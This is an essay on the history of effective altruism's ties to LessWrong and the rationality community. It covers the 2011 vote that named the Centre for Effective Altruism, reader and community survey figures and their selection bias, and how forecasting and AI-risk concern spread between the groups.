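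For some people the order was the reverse of what the first account suggests. *A personal history of involvement with effective altruism* recounts how its writer followed GiveWell before taking to LessWrong. Several people had recommended the site from 2008, but the writer preferred number theory. In early 2010 Brian Tomasik, a Felicifia regular, pointed out some of Alexander's posts on utilitarianism. This time the writer stayed, and through LessWrong got to know Nick Beckstead, who later worked at Oxford.

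### The vote of December 2011

MacAskill went through his old emails to write a history of the name "effective altruism". In 2011 Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours wanted to set up a single charity so that they could hire staff, and they needed a name for the charity and a word for the people involved. The usual term was "super-hardcore do-gooder", which was a joke. MacAskill complained in an email that October that "do-gooder" was the current term "and it sucks".

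People sent in suggestions, and one of the group sorted them into three lists: words for a kind of person (such as altruist, utilitarian or philanthropist), adjectives (such as hardcore, rational, evidence-based and effective), and words for an organisation. A list of 15 full names came from these. "Rational" appeared in four of them, including Rational Altruist Community and Alliance for Rational Compassion, and "effective" in two.

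On 5 December 2011, the name "Centre for Effective Altruism" won the vote by a clear margin. MacAskill lists 17 voters, including Ord, Beckstead and Wage, but isn't certain that the list is complete. At least four of them had been active on Felicifia, and none seems to have worked for the Singularity Institute. MacAskill had pushed for "effective". Michelle Hutchinson preferred "Rational Altruism", and people from Leverage Research, a small American organisation, preferred "Strategic Altruism", though nobody felt very strongly about the choice.

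MacAskill didn't intend to use the name "effective altruism" publicly. He thought the idea was too abstract to catch on, but Geoff Anders of Leverage and Mark Lee, one of the voters, told him he was wrong. 80,000 Hours put up a page about effective altruism in March 2012, and a Facebook group followed in November. MacAskill thinks Singer's TED talk, which went online in May 2013, settled the matter. GiveWell kept using "rational altruism" for a while.

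The name therefore came from Oxford. The four "rational" options show that people there liked the word, but philosophers and economists used it long before LessWrong.

### What LessWrong's readers believed

Alexander ran the first survey of LessWrong's readers in 2009. *Survey results* covers 166 people with a mean age of 27, 160 of them men. On average, they gave humanity a 73% chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe that killed more than 90% of people. Like most effective altruists, nearly three quarters of those who described their moral views were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results.

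But these readers weren't an obvious audience for Giving What We Can. Of the 146 with an opinion on aid to Africa, 42 thought it was almost always bad and 24 thought it was almost always good. The other 80 thought it could do good in a few cases when done right, which is fairly close to GiveWell's view.

By late 2011 the survey had 1,090 respondents. *2011 Survey Results* reports that the average estimate of the chance of avoiding catastrophe had fallen to 68%. When asked which risk they feared most, 17.8% chose an engineered pandemic and, after five years of Yudkowsky's essays, only 16.5% chose an unfriendly AI. People with closer ties to the site were more likely to choose AI.

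In 2013 and 2014, the median donation among LessWrong readers who called themselves effective altruists was $0. *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014* attributes this to youth and low incomes, and reports that the effective altruists gave more than other readers once age and income were taken into account.

### Who answers a survey

All these figures come from people who happened to see a survey link and chose to click on it, which can bias the results substantially. Hurford and colleagues compared effective altruists who reached their 2014 survey through LessWrong with those in LessWrong's own 2013 survey. Excluding students, the median donation was $1,000 in the first group and $50 in the second.

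Hurford and colleagues had posted their survey on LessWrong, but not on the websites of GiveWell, Giving What We Can or 80,000 Hours. Of the 813 people, 288 arrived through the LessWrong link. Suppose that LessWrong's readers were twice as likely as everyone else to see the survey, so each of those 288 should count as half a person. In the worst case, all 255 who first heard of the movement through LessWrong were among them. The site's share would then fall from 31% to

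127.5 / (525 + 144) ≈ 19%

which is still slightly ahead of friends, the next most common answer. 80,000 Hours had also surveyed its own users, and LessWrong came second there, after the Oxford groups. So the site was probably a major source of members, if not always the largest.

The second account does nearly as well on the raw numbers. Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, GiveWell, Singer's talk and the charity he founded together introduced 231 people, against LessWrong's 255. Their supporters were also the ones most likely to be missing. Giving What We Can had 644 members by November 2014, but Hurford and colleagues found only 72 people who said they had given a tenth of their income or more. (Many members were students, who didn't yet have to.)

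The first survey came more than two years after the vote, so it doesn't show who was there at the start. In the 2024 survey, only 7.7% of men and 3.6% of women had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong. Personal contacts (17.9%) and 80,000 Hours (15.8%) were now the most common sources. Among 220 people who gave details of a book or article, about a third named Singer and fewer than 4% named Yudkowsky. Alexander's blog was the source for 8.4% of all respondents, but it had also linked to the survey. Excluding people who followed that link, the figure was 4.6%.

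### Habits of thought

In a history written for effective altruists in the 2020s, a long-time reader of both blogs credits the rationality community mainly with shaping how effective altruists reason. The writer says they learned to treat beliefs as probabilities, to admire people with good forecasting records, and to choose by expected value, which is the average of an action's possible results weighted by their probabilities. The same writer calls many of the claims in the Sequences "hilariously false", and so has no obvious wish to flatter Yudkowsky.

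The case that effective altruism borrowed from the rationality community is most convincing for the habit of putting numbers on beliefs. LessWrong's surveys asked readers for dozens of probabilities and checked a few. The 2011 survey asked readers to guess the year Newton published his *Principia* and say how sure they were of being close. Of those who said 100%, 28.6% were wrong. Stating a probability lets other people check how accurate a belief is, though it doesn't make the belief accurate. Effective altruists now do this routinely, which neither Singer nor the economists running trials had done.

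Forecasting reached effective altruism by two routes. Robin Hanson had promoted prediction markets on Overcoming Bias, while Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments came from academic psychology, with funding from the American intelligence community. LessWrong's readers helped popularize both methods, which others had invented.

The case that effective altruism borrowed from the rationality community is weakest for expected value. Singer had led Ord and Wage to calculate how many lives their money could save, and economists and utilitarians had reasoned this way for generations. LessWrong's writers added a willingness to apply this reasoning to tiny chances of enormous results, which GiveWell resisted. LessWrong's writers also supplied some of the teaching material. Effective altruists reposted Yudkowsky's essay on fuzzies and utilons on their own forum in 2019, and by 2023 it was available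 there in Italian, Portuguese and Japanese.

Many effective altruist organisations now give job applicants a task that takes a few hours, and mark it without knowing whose it is. The same long-time reader traces this practice to worry about cognitive bias. It is one of the more practical uses of ideas about bias, though other employers used work samples long before.

### Concern about AI

The first account is strongest on AI. The Singularity Institute had been warning about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, when no charity evaluator was interested. Early on, MacAskill went to long seminars on superintelligence at Bostrom's institute and decided that building a movement to help people now was a better use of his time. He would have guessed that a book on the subject might sell one or two thousand copies, but Bostrom's *Superintelligence* sold 200,000.

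The two accounts are hard to separate because Bostrom was an Oxford philosopher whose institute hosted Overcoming Bias. Effective altruists could have learned about existential risk from him without reading Yudkowsky. But Yudkowsky had already worked on much of the argument about AI, and Karnofsky, whose grants later paid for much of the work, encountered that argument through LessWrong.

LessWrong also sent people to causes other than AI. Of the effective altruists who reached the 2014 survey from the site, 66% supported work on poverty and 46% supported work on existential risk. Across the whole sample, 579 people supported work on poverty and 332 supported work on AI. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that poverty and AI were level by 2024, with around 70% of some 1,850 respondents rating each as a top or near-top priority. AI was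 slightly more often the single top choice, and the most committed members rated it higher than the others did.

### What they left behind

Effective altruists didn't adopt the rationality community's training in reasoning. Giving What We Can asked its members to give away a tenth of their income, and GiveWell requested evidence from charities. Neither required anyone to practise probability or study their own biases first. A donor could read GiveWell's recommendations and send a cheque, much as Hanson thought sensible people should rely on specialists.

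Many effective altruists liked the idea of teaching rationality. In the 2014 survey, 411 people listed rationality among the causes they supported, more than listed AI, and 45 had given money to CFAR. But they treated it as one more cause a person might choose. Someone who joined in Sydney around 2014 remembered sharing events with the local LessWrong group, transhumanists and a small political party, mostly to increase attendance.
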